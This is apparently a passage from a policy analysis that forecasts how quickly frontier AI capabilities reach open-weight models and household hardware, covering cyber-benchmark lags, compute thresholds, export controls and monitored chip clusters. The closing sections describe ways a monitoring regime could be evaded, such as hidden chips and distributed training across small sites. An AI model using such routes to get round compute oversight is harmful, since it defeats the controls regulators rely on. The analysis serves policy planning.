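The cells in the table add up to a 21% chance that household training reaches the 2026 frontier within three years, 58% within five and 79% within seven. The table holds g at 1.40, but this simplification has little effect because 13% growth would move the central estimate only from 4.9 to 5.8 years.

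But the inputs are probably not independent. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind closed models, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests, both the starting gap and the catch-up rate are smaller than they thought. The likely combinations are then a small gap with slow software progress and a large gap with fast software progress, which narrows the range to between 4.0 and 6.2 years. A capability that appears only in very large training runs would instead combine a large gap with a slowly falling compute requirement, so the date could be 10.6 years away. Assuming independence may therefore make the range too wide or too narrow, depending on where the errors come from.

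Trends also break. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models. In an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham date a much sharper break in pre-training loss to February 2026. If breaks came at random about once every two years, a five-year projection would have only an 8% chance of avoiding one. Two cases are weak evidence for that frequency. Both also concern the frontier, and faster progress there need not lower the requirement for older capabilities at the same rate.

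A break can also be temporary. gw attributes the 2026 break to a backlog, citing OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A simulation can allow for breaks by changing the catch-up rate at a random time in each run. In the central case, the household would wait 5.8 years if the slowdown came after one year instead of two, and 4.1 years if it came after three.

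Some uncertainties are choices that people have yet to make, and it is clearer to show these as separate scenarios. Epoch AI does this in its projections of how many models will exceed given amounts of training compute, where each scenario has its own 80% interval for uncertain inputs such as price-performance. In a forecast of private access, the release of weights deserves the same treatment. Suppose there is a 70% chance that someone releases or leaks suitable weights promptly, and a 90% chance that a home version follows within two years if they do. With the 9% chance of household training in that time, the probability of private access within two years is

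0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 66%

If the chance of a release is 30%, the result is 33%. The inputs are invented, but no plausible change in a chip trend could move a two-year forecast that much. A complete distribution should also leave some probability for "never", since the requirement may stop falling before it reaches a household's budget. Genewein and colleagues warn that errors grow so quickly under exponential growth that a median may be of little use for decisions. Decision-makers often need a different figure anyway, such as the earliest date with at least a 10% chance.

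### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues model what the same trends do for everyone else. An actor invests i dollars in training compute. Hardware price-performance, f_h, turns the money into a compute budget b, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns that budget into a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance requires less investment (the access effect) and a given investment yields better performance (the performance effect).

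*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which algorithms improve threefold a year. A model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would then take about 1,000 in 2024, so a developer with 1,000 chips could train it, which is the access effect. A leader that still has 10,000 could use the same improvements to train a model that would have taken 90,000 with 2022 methods.

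In their basic scenario, Pilz and colleagues follow a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, all with constant budgets. The large investor crosses the threshold for "Capability X" first, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the individual gets there, the large investor has moved well beyond X. The scenario assumes that everyone benefits equally from new methods and can use only the models they train themselves. Both assumptions are unrealistic, because leading companies keep many of their methods secret, which slows followers down, and individuals can use published weights instead of training a model.

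The effect of cheaper training also depends on the type of innovation behind it. Epoch AI argues that distillation mostly has an access effect, since a student model seldom surpasses the best teacher. The design changes in DeepSeek's V3 model, by contrast, should improve even the largest training runs, which gives leaders a reason to spend more. A forecaster who sees training costs fall suddenly should find out which type of innovation caused it before concluding that the leaders' advantage has shrunk.

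### Why the lead can grow while a capability spreads

According to Epoch AI's dashboard for November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In the sixfold case, the household reaches the 2026 frontier level after 4.4 years with 3.5 × 10²² FLOP. If fivefold growth continued until then, a frontier run would use 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That would be 3.7 million times the household's compute, up from 12,800 times at the start of the period.

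The household's lag behind the leader would also grow. Each year, the leader's compute grows fivefold and its methods improve sixfold, so its effective compute grows 30-fold. The household's compute grows 1.4-fold, and with the same improvement in methods its effective compute grows 8.4-fold. The household therefore takes ln 30 / ln 8.4 = 1.6 years to match each year of frontier progress. A capability that appears at the frontier in late 2027 would reach household training after 5.0 years instead of 4.4.

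Fivefold growth may not last. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, leading developers have outgrown the rest of the world partly because they started with a small share of its chips. Once they hold most of the world's chips, their growth will depend on total production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Even at that rate, the frontier's compute advantage over the household would widen 13-fold in 4.4 years. It would shrink only if frontier compute grew less than 1.4-fold a year.

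This could happen if the market became saturated. Epoch AI notes that spending on computers rose to about 1% of US output by 2000 and then declined relative to the economy, even as computers got cheaper. A similar plateau in AI spending would let followers catch up. Leaders could still be ahead for other reasons. Kaplan disclosed that many frontier models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that better methods already account for a good part of their lead.

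### When the lead protects other people

A stronger model in responsible hands can offset a weaker one in dangerous hands, but only in some fields. Computer security is the most favourable case, because the defender and the attacker are looking for the same flaws. The defender also starts earlier, with a better model and far more copies of it. The extra copies would help even if models reached a *performance ceiling*, a point beyond which improvement has no practical value. Recognition of handwritten digits reached this point in the early 2000s, with accuracy above 99%. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller actors to catch up in quality once models reach a ceiling, leaving the leaders with only the advantage of scale.

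In biology, a lead in compute may help defenders much less. A company with an excellent protein model may still be unable to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. When offence has this kind of natural advantage, a larger lead doesn't solve the problem, and the date when the capability spreads matters more than how far ahead the defender is.

Where defence can work, it still has to be ready in time. Suppose a country needs three years to replace vulnerable equipment. It will finish in time if attackers have to train their own models on household power, which becomes possible after about five years in the central case, but not if they can download a model and run it at home within 10 to 16 months. The country also has less time to prepare against a state or a large company, since either can train models much closer to the frontier than an individual can.

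The leader must also be willing and allowed to help. Pilz and colleagues doubt that companies will always build defences unprompted, so governments may have to pay for them. Some defences need access that people may refuse to give. A security system may have to act inside sensitive networks without waiting for approval, and protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages. If the most advanced models are hard to control, using them for defence adds a new danger, and a developer that slows down to make them safe loses part of its lead.

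The developer with the most compute may not be the first to reach a dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same period. Hardware running on the household circuit could do that much computation in little more than a day. For a dangerous model that needed the same amount of training compute, the formula gives a date in the past, and the only remaining barriers are data and expertise.

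## Testing the method on capabilities that have already spread

A *back-test* checks a method for projecting dates by running it on the past. The forecaster picks a capability whose date of first appearance is known, projects when access would become wide using only growth rates that someone could have estimated on that date, and compares the projection with the actual date. Keeping later knowledge out is difficult because most published rates come from data from both before and after the starting date.

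### An image classifier for five dollars

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz report that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell about 200-fold, and if $5 counts as wide access, the capability took four years to spread.

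Heim and Pilz also give the two rates behind the fall. Hardware price-performance doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for 93% accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over four years,

hardware: 2^(4/2) = 4-fold

software: 2^(48/9) = 40-fold

together: 4 × 40 = 160-fold

At these rates, the cost would have reached $5 about two months later than it did. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 26% of the 200-fold fall and software for 70%, leaving 4% unaccounted for.

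The match is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the software rate was estimated partly from data for the years it is supposed to predict. A forecaster in 2017 could have taken the two-year hardware doubling from Moore's law but might have had a much worse estimate for software. If the forecaster had assumed a software halving time of 18 months instead of nine, the projection would have been two and a half years late.

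### GPT-4's scores on one gaming card

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and an updated version in June. In Epoch AI's study of models that fit on a gaming graphics card, the June version scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond and 1,275 points on LM Arena. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored 33% on GPQA-Diamond in April 2024 but only 1,201 on LM Arena. Google's Gemma 2 27B beat both of the June version's scores in June 2024, so models that fit on a gaming card took a year to catch up with it on these two benchmarks.

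To project that date from June 2023, start with the best gaming card of the time, the RTX 4090, which has room for a 4-bit model with 27 billion parameters. GPT-4 had 67 times as many. Memory on the top gaming card had grown from 11 to 24 gigabytes between 2018 and 2022, or about 1.2-fold a year. For software, the forecaster could have borrowed the image-recognition rate, at which training compute falls 2.5-fold a year. With a constant ratio of training data to parameters, model size would then fall 1.6-fold a year. The wait is then

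t = ln 67 / (ln 1.6 + ln 1.2) = 6.4 years

using unrounded rates. The table compares both back-tests with what happened.

| Event | Hardware trend alone | With the image-recognition software trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier for $5 | 2032 | 2021 | 2021 |
| GPT-4's scores on one gaming card | 2044 | 2029 | 2024 |

The same software rate worked well for image classifiers but was more than five years off for a language model. More than half of that error comes from the assumption about training data. Using the observed 3.1-fold yearly growth in data per parameter moves the predicted date to late 2026. The rest of the error probably comes from faster progress in language models and from GPT-4 having been much larger than its scores required. Even the rate of 5.6-fold a year, estimated from later models, gives a date of August 2025, 14 months too late. For a model that has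 just set a record, the measured access lag is a better guide than any shrinkage rate. This case can't independently confirm the lag, though, because Epoch AI's lag study includes the same models.

Newer hardware contributed nothing to the second event. The RTX 4090, which could run Gemma 2 27B, went on sale before GPT-4 came out.

Hardware did contribute to the fall in the cost of *training* a model at this level. In Scher's data, the compute needed for roughly GPT-4's score fell about 150-fold in 28 months. If hardware performance per dollar grew 40% a year, it rose 2.2-fold over the same period, so the cost fell about 330-fold. Software accounts for 86% of that drop on a logarithmic scale, compared with 70% for the image classifier.

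### Whether general tests can stand in for dangerous skills

A high score on GPQA-Diamond is not dangerous in itself, so these back-tests are useful for security only if dangerous skills spread at about the same pace as test scores. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has results that can be used to compare the two. It covers a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. It also includes scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted two months earlier because of its hacking ability.

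| Test | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School mathematics competitions | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs to public software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Security puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench | Exploiting known flaws in a browser engine | 21.4% | 57.2% |

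Both models score close to the maximum on the science and mathematics tests, so those tests can no longer separate them. A forecaster who relied on them would conclude that the open-weight model had nearly caught up. The gap on PortBench, which does not test security, is about as wide as the gap on ExploitBench. PortBench is also private, so no developer could have trained a model on its questions. The wide gaps may therefore be due as much to the difficulty and secrecy of the tests as to differences in hacking ability.

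Measured in months, however, GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber capability than in general capability. CAISI's combined scores put it level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general capability, a lag of six months, and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capability, a lag of four months. But a lag in months doesn't show how much the frontier has advanced since, so GLM-5.2 could be four months behind and still have less than half of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench.

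The British institute, AISI, has tested more of these models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index instead.

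| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Internal tests | Closed frontier | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Short tasks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Over 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
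| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Both models that AISI tested in 2026 were further behind on the long attack than on short tasks. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or long-term planning. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing one doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run company.

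Barry's cyber lag is two or three months longer than the four-month general lag that Epoch AI found for 2026. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest instead that the cyber lag is shorter than the general one. On balance, it seems sensible to forecast the cyber lag by adding two or three months to the general lag, with a few months of error either way.

None of these evaluations gives a comparable lag for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested. But this test measures safeguards rather than skill, because it doesn't check whether the answers are right. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. A forecast for biology therefore has to start from the general lag, with a wider margin of error, and near-equal scores on science exams are poor evidence that the lag has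 disappeared.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said the model had made a leap in both finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. The evidence for a leap is much better for developing exploits than for finding flaws.

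Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the rise may reflect more searching. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

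The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the flaw analyses that Anthropic had showcased. The researchers knew which flaws to look for, which is easier than searching unfamiliar code. Still, some ability to recognise flaws had evidently reached small models before Anthropic restricted anything. In April, it was therefore more useful to forecast the spread of the harder skills, exploit development and long attacks.

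AISI's tests of 2025 models showed a lag of 6 to 10 months, which suggested that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. There was reason to expect a longer wait, because CAISI had found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in cyber. Mythos Preview was also seven months ahead of trend, and a forecaster might have added those months to the lag, which would have moved the range to May to September 2027.

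In July, open-weight models were still well behind the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 on average. On the multi-step attack "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, but K3 had no verified successes on a harder set of problems.

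Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap has "broadly held".

Mythos 5 scores modestly above Mythos Preview on exploit tests, so a model that equals Mythos 5 in long attacks has probably matched Mythos Preview on those tests too. If so, the capability took about seven months to spread, which fits the forecast based on the 2025 lag, and the leap at the frontier added no noticeable delay. One success on three ranges is limited support for the method, but it is a fairer test than the earlier two because all the 2025 data predate the capability.

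The answer is less clear for exploit development. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes GLM-5.3's exploits for six Firefox releases, which show that open-weight models had at least part of the skill by November. However, Lee's test included no direct comparison with Mythos Preview, and Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro to be worse at this skill.

None of this has reached private hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a model with about three trillion parameters, which needs a small server. If the two-year lag for long single-agent tasks holds, a gaming card should be able to run a model with Mythos Preview's ability around spring 2028. Later evaluations can check this projection.

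The general lag would have been a poor substitute here. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, but Mythos 5 was already about 150 days old.

### Errors that recur

A forecaster who picks the starting date after seeing the outcome can get almost any lag. On its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI scores the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126.2 and the June version at 121.9. Gemma 2 27B passed the June version after 12 months, but the first model of that size in the index to pass the March version was Microsoft's Phi-4, after 21 months. The error margins of the two GPT-4 scores overlap, so the difference may not be real. The index has no score for Qwen2.5 32B, from September 2024, which may have passed the March version sooner. Because the choice of version changes the lag by nine months, the forecaster should give a wide range. Similarly, some sceptics found Mythos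 Preview no better than GPT-5.5 because they used benchmark results from an early version.

Phi-4 also looks like a small model tuned to benchmarks. It scored 57.5% on GPQA-Diamond, nearly twice the June GPT-4's 31%, but its LM Arena score was slightly lower, at 1,258 points against GPT-4's 1,275. A model that does much better on public exams than on private tests or in users' votes has probably been tuned to the exams. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

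Changes in training method mostly cause errors in forecasts of when a new capability will appear. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year after their introduction in September 2024. The older trend would have reached GPT-5's score in mid-2027, about two years after the model came out in August 2025. However, the new method spread quickly to small models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 60% on GPQA-Diamond in September 2024, and a 33-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% in January 2025. The time a capability takes to spread may therefore be more stable than the date it first appears.

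Price shocks distort any series in dollars. If chip prices doubled, a cost falling as fast as the image classifier's (3.8-fold a year) would reach its target six months late, while a date forecast only from hardware doubling every two years would slip by two years. Plotting the FLOP required beside the dollar cost helps detect a shock. If the dollar line flattens, as it probably did for private buyers in 2025 and 2026 because of memory prices, while the FLOP line keeps falling, the capability is still getting easier to reproduce. Prices can also mislead in the other direction. At advertised prices, AISI's runs on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Differences that large may partly reflect what each company chooses to charge.

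Withheld and delayed releases are the hardest to correct for because they depend on decisions rather than trends. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about eleven days after announcing the model, and Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures in the meantime. That delay hardly matters to a forecast. Maier also describes a deliberate reduction in exploit-writing ability, which matters more because it can make a skill look technically difficult when the developer has held it back. A sign of this is that one skill lags far behind a model's other abilities.

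When developers withhold capabilities, back-tests also underestimate the average lag, because capabilities that every developer keeps closed never enter the sample. A forecaster can reduce this bias by including restricted capabilities that nobody has matched yet and counting the time since each appeared as a minimum lag.

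## Using the projection to set thresholds and controls

Compute limits are effective only while a dangerous capability needs more compute than they allow. A limit set in FLOP or chips stays the same until lawmakers change it, while the capability needs less compute each year and ordinary equipment supplies more. The projected dates therefore show roughly how long a limit can remain effective and how long defenders have to prepare.

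### Training compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Companies disclose how they manage risks, and government bodies check what they say. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

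A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because more developers can afford to cross it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects this growth for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model in its data to exceed that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The table shows the three scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
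| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

Electricity limits these numbers. Epoch AI lowered its investment assumptions because the total power needed for all the projected training runs in 2030 was unreasonably high in the median and aggressive scenarios. The counts include only notable models, and a model with several later variants counts once. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

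While the threshold covers more models, the capability it was meant to mark takes less and less compute to reach. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by common estimates, twice the EU threshold. After the 150-fold fall in required compute in Scher's data, a developer could roughly match GPT-4's score with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a seventieth of the compute that triggers the EU presumption.

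California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs has a similar problem, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less compute than that. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that this threshold alone can miss capable models, and that relying on it left an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

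A tenfold cut makes up for one year of catch-up if the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, or for about two years if it falls threefold. To keep tracking one capability, the threshold would have to fall as fast as the requirement:

threshold after t years = initial threshold / a^t

where a is the yearly fall in the compute needed. The table starts from 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 and uses the slow, central and fast software cases, in which progress slows after two years.

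| December | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 2029 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² |
| 2031 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10²⁰ |

In the central case, the threshold would reach 10²³ FLOP in early 2031. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably exceeded that amount by May 2025, so the regulator would be responsible for hundreds of old models as well as the new ones. By late 2031, a household circuit could power enough hardware to reach the threshold, and the regulator could no longer find everyone who crossed it.

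If the aim is to supervise the leading companies, the threshold has to rise instead. Setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover a manageable number of models, about 11 in 2030 in Epoch's median scenario. But the threshold would then rise with frontier compute, about fivefold a year at the current rate, and would soon exclude models as capable as those that first caused concern. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long, so a law should specify whether its threshold is meant to track the frontier or a fixed capability.

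Supporters of compute thresholds expect them to change over time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators update their thresholds and combine them with other metrics. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to amend its figure as algorithms and hardware improve. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, whereas capability tests require a model. Regulators could therefore use a low compute threshold to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide which duties apply.

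Another option is to limit the result of training instead of the compute used. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki for companies to agree on limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Better training methods weaken a limit on compute, but they would not weaken a limit on loss in the same way. Companies would also need capability tests to account for the gains from reinforcement learning.

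### Who pays for a lower threshold

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in proposed federal legislation. He argues that small developers would face costs that rich laboratories can easily absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

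This objection is fairly weak against a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP today and much stronger against one that keeps falling to track a capability. A 90-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s at 40% utilisation, or $84 million worth of chips at $26,000 each. Few start-ups own that many, though they can rent them. A 10²³ FLOP run of the same length takes 32 H100s, worth about $840,000, which many start-ups and university departments could afford.

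Anthropic's recommendation covers large developers, and McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. This is some evidence that the company isn't simply trying to burden its rivals, but it doesn't address Sacks's point about who can afford the paperwork. Exempting companies with low revenue would address it, but would also leave out small developers that train a dangerous model and publish its weights, and those developers matter most in a forecast of private access.

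### Export controls

US export controls limit which chips foreign buyers, particularly those in China, can get. The first rule, from October 2022, covered chips with both a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which used nearly the same silicon as its banned chips but had slower links. A 2023 rule banned those as well and added limits on performance density, or TPP per square millimetre of die.

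Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the fastest chip available in the United States, the B300, with the fastest chip Nvidia could export under each set of rules.

| Rules | Gap in TPP | Gap in TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 3.54-fold | Not given |
| 2025, with the H20 as the fastest exportable chip | 23.6-fold | 5.16-fold |
| After approval of the H200 in December 2025 | 3.54-fold | 2.57-fold |

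The December decision allows sales of the H200 to approved customers, with the US government taking a 25% fee. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, also qualifies for more lenient licence reviews under the January 2026 rule. A chip just under that rule's TPP limit of 21,000 would reduce the gap with the B300 to 2.7-fold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei urged the United States to maintain export controls while seeking cooperation with China on AI safety.

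The gap per chip overstates the disadvantage, since a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. For someone with a fixed budget, the gap per dollar is a better guide, and the projection formula turns it into a delay:

delay = ln(gap) / (ln a + ln g)

Here g is the yearly growth in computing per dollar, about 1.49-fold. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, the 5.16-fold gap delays a developer by about seven months and the 2.57-fold gap by about four. If it falls threefold a year, the delays are 13 and eight months. The calculation leaves out the 25% fee and assumes the developer can buy as many chips as the budget allows.

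Supply may be the tighter constraint. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would drop to 2.2% by 2027. Epoch AI puts the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Yet a country can be far behind in total capacity and still train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. The single-site record was already 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, and 7% of that is about 53,000, enough for a run of that size in eight weeks at 40% utilisation.

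These controls affect private users indirectly. Nobody needs an export licence for the MacBook or older Nvidia card that runs a small model. But Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models, so delaying those companies would probably delay private access too. A delay of four to seven months would usefully extend an access lag of 10 to 16 months. Chinese developers can recover some of the loss by renting chips in other countries, which the controls do not prevent, or by distilling American models.

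Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any such gap will last. They compare the controls to Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop rival industries in the United States and continental Europe. They also note that DeepSeek reportedly made up for the H800's slow links with better software. But a control doesn't have to last for decades if a country needs only a few months to finish a defence.

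### Limits on unmonitored clusters

In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a much stricter international agreement, which Barnett uses as the basis for his analysis. States everywhere would ban training above a set amount of compute and move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. Devices on the chips would check for prohibited training, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. States would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and verify one another's compliance. People could still use existing models.

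The agreement concentrates on training because training is easier to find than running a model. If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster that could run it, including small ones. They couldn't rely on the developer to delete it, because training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips and Barnett considers verified deletion an unsolved problem.

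The table shows how small an unmonitored cluster must be, using the central software case and a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. One H100 at 40% utilisation does 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, or 1.25 × 10²² in a year. It accounts for about 2 kilowatts of the site's power, including its share of the rest of the server, the network and cooling. Later rows assume that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year.

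| December | Compute needed | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run | H100-equivalents for a one-year run | Site power for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 8,000 | 66 megawatts |
| 2027 | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 800 | 4.7 megawatts |
| 2028 | 10²⁴ | 320 | 80 | 340 kilowatts |
| 2029 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 110 | 27 | 80 kilowatts |
| 2031 | 3.7 × 10²² | 12 | 3 | 4.6 kilowatts |

If the agreement allowed eight H100s without monitoring, their owner could train a model with the capability in a year-long run from about early 2031. The table also shows why the agreement restricts research. If software stopped improving, the number of H100-equivalents needed for training would stay at the 2026 level, and a limit in those units could last indefinitely. With open research, inspectors would have to look for clusters a hundred times smaller within two years.

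Enforcing the research restrictions would be difficult. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which may be feasible because relatively few people can advance the frontier. But some could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments might not admit inspectors to their own classified programmes. If AI systems could do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers would achieve much less. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a method that thousands of people have learned.

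Chips also spread, and although most AI computing capacity is in a few large data centres, a small untracked fraction can be enough for a large training run. At current requirements, 8,000 H100s hidden by smugglers or governments could train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in a year. Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track than those already sold, because a handful of factories make nearly all of them. He recommends tamper-resistant location devices on new chips and fewer direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing capacity from large data centres instead.

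*Distributed training* could make size limits ineffective even if inspectors knew where every large cluster was. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the weights after every step, so developers put them in one place with very fast links. Newer methods let separate sites train for many steps between exchanges. A hundred groups with eight H100s each would all comply with an eight-chip limit, but if they combined their equipment without loss, they would have the 800 H100s needed for a year-long run in December 2027.

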